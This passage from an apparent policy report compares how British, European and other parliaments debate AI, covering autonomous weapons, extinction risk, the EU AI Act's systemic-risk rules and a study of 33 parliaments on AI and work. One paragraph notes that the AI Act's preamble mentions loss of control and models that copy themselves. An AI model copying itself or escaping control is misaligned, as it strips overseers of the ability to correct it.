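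In June, Baroness Helic, a Conservative, told the Lords that autonomous weapons might matter as much as the arrival of nuclear arms, but would be "comparatively cheap, scalable and accessible". She asked whether ministers supported international efforts to regulate or ban them (Langford 2026, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*). Legislators in Washington have voiced the same fear that the weapons will spread. But British speakers are readier than Americans to link new weapons with the risk of extinction. Hunt, Strasburger and Mohamed all listed new weapons among the risks of advanced AI, while the US senators who object to autonomous weapons mostly don't mention extinction.

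### The European Parliament's two votes on war

In September 2018, the European Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against "killer robots"* reported that the resolution passed by an overwhelming majority and that members argued "machines cannot make decisions like men do". The resolution was not binding, because defense policy belongs mainly to the EU's member states.

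Six years later, the Parliament had real power over the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. But the Act excludes systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, which means the Parliament has taken its strictest position on uses of AI that it can't regulate.

On January 22, 2026, the European Parliament voted 483 to 68, with 76 abstentions, for a resolution on drones. Its *Drones and new systems of warfare* says that mass-produced precision weapons have permanently changed the battlefield. Reinis Pozņaks, the Latvian conservative who drafted the text, wanted drones and defenses against them at every level of European military planning, according to ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*. His report also calls for an "autonomous" drone industry, meaning one that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Nordic Defence Sector's *European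 Parliament adopts report on drone warfare* mentions Chinese components in particular.

A member could vote for both resolutions without contradiction, because a person can steer a drone. But the threat under discussion is now an army. In a separate resolution, members condemned Russia's "reckless and increasingly frequent and severe actions" in European airspace, according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries should be allowed to shoot down drones*.

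In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in her annual address to the European Parliament. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar later chose. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the law's preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves. Europe already has rules like those Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are still negotiating, and it adopted them with much less talk of extinction.

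### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from the lower or only chambers of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, about one in 285. The model then labeled what each speaker thought AI would do to workers and what the speaker wanted done. When judging whether a speech was relevant, the model agreed with a human coder 97.8 percent of the time.

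Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to enable and invest in AI, 21.8 percent were to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent were to provide training, and 2.3 percent were to compensate workers. The parties differed as follows.

| Party family | How speakers described AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90 percent of speeches | Regulate and restrict |
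| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enable and invest, on balance |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 percent, a threat in about a third | Enable and invest |

A speech could mention both a threat and an opportunity, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Members of the radical right talk about AI much as business-friendly conservatives do, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

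Speakers in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States strongly tended to present AI as an opportunity, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the more worried. In Canada, a Liberal linked public investment in AI to well-paid future jobs, and a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party wanted unemployment insurance for people whom AI replaces. In Germany, the Left party asked for limits on how employers use AI.

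The study is about jobs, so it can show how parties line up on AI but not what they think about extinction or weapons. It also leaves out the European Parliament, the House of Lords and everything after April 2026. It does contain a trace of the race frame. Fear of falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8 percent of the talk of threats, and competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 percent of the talk of opportunities, so a member who worries about losing to China could be counted under either heading.

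In their 2021 coalition agreement, the three parties forming Germany's government rejected lethal weapons wholly beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban. The agreement also allowed the army to arm drones that a person steers, and parliamentary committees approved missiles for them in April 2022. The British government also opposes lethal weapons wholly beyond human control but doesn't want a treaty banning them.

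### Why the arguments differ

Military power explains part of the difference. Britain is unlikely to build superintelligence before the United States or China does, so its lawmakers give up less by proposing that nobody build it. In the two-country game described earlier, a country loses by holding back when its rival pulls ahead, but Britain is already behind. Its position also means that a British ban would achieve little alone, so nearly everyone at Westminster who wants one also wants a treaty. Britain has more to lose from a ban on AI weapons, because it has an army and Russia is close. The European Parliament commands no soldiers, so it had less to lose by demanding one.

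The British AI industry is large enough to make ministers careful about regulating it. Google DeepMind is based in London, Hunt ranked Britain third in the world for AI investment, and Lloyd listed five zones for new data centers and a fund of more than £500 million for British start-ups. But many of the companies are American, so Kidron can support both stricter rules and a stronger national industry. Britain's main advantage may be in testing. The Associated Press put the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about eight times that of its American equivalent, so Britain already has testing capacity that other countries would need if they required safety tests.

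European ministers can appeal to treaties more easily than American officials can. Britain and every EU country belong to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified it and reviews weapons under its own policy. The British government can therefore tell the Lords that existing law already prohibits what they fear. Newer agreements are less useful for this argument because they leave out national defense, as the AI Act does and as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Lloyd praised, also does.

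Electoral and party systems affect who speaks about AI. Members of the House of Lords don't run for election, so no super PAC can threaten them. Backbenchers can support a bill that the government will block, and they won't have to answer for its effects. In much of Europe, people who want to restrict AI can vote for a green or radical-left party. In the United States, they have to compete for influence inside the Democratic Party, and their most vocal advocate is Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats.

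Chueri and Törnberg find that parties in government are keener on AI than parties in opposition, and Labour fits this pattern fairly well. Its 2024 manifesto, written in opposition, promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2026, after more than two years of Labour government, the Commons committee was still listing the legal powers that Britain lacked. Burnham's warning goes against the pattern, but his main proposal is an agreement among governments that he hopes to reach in November 2027.
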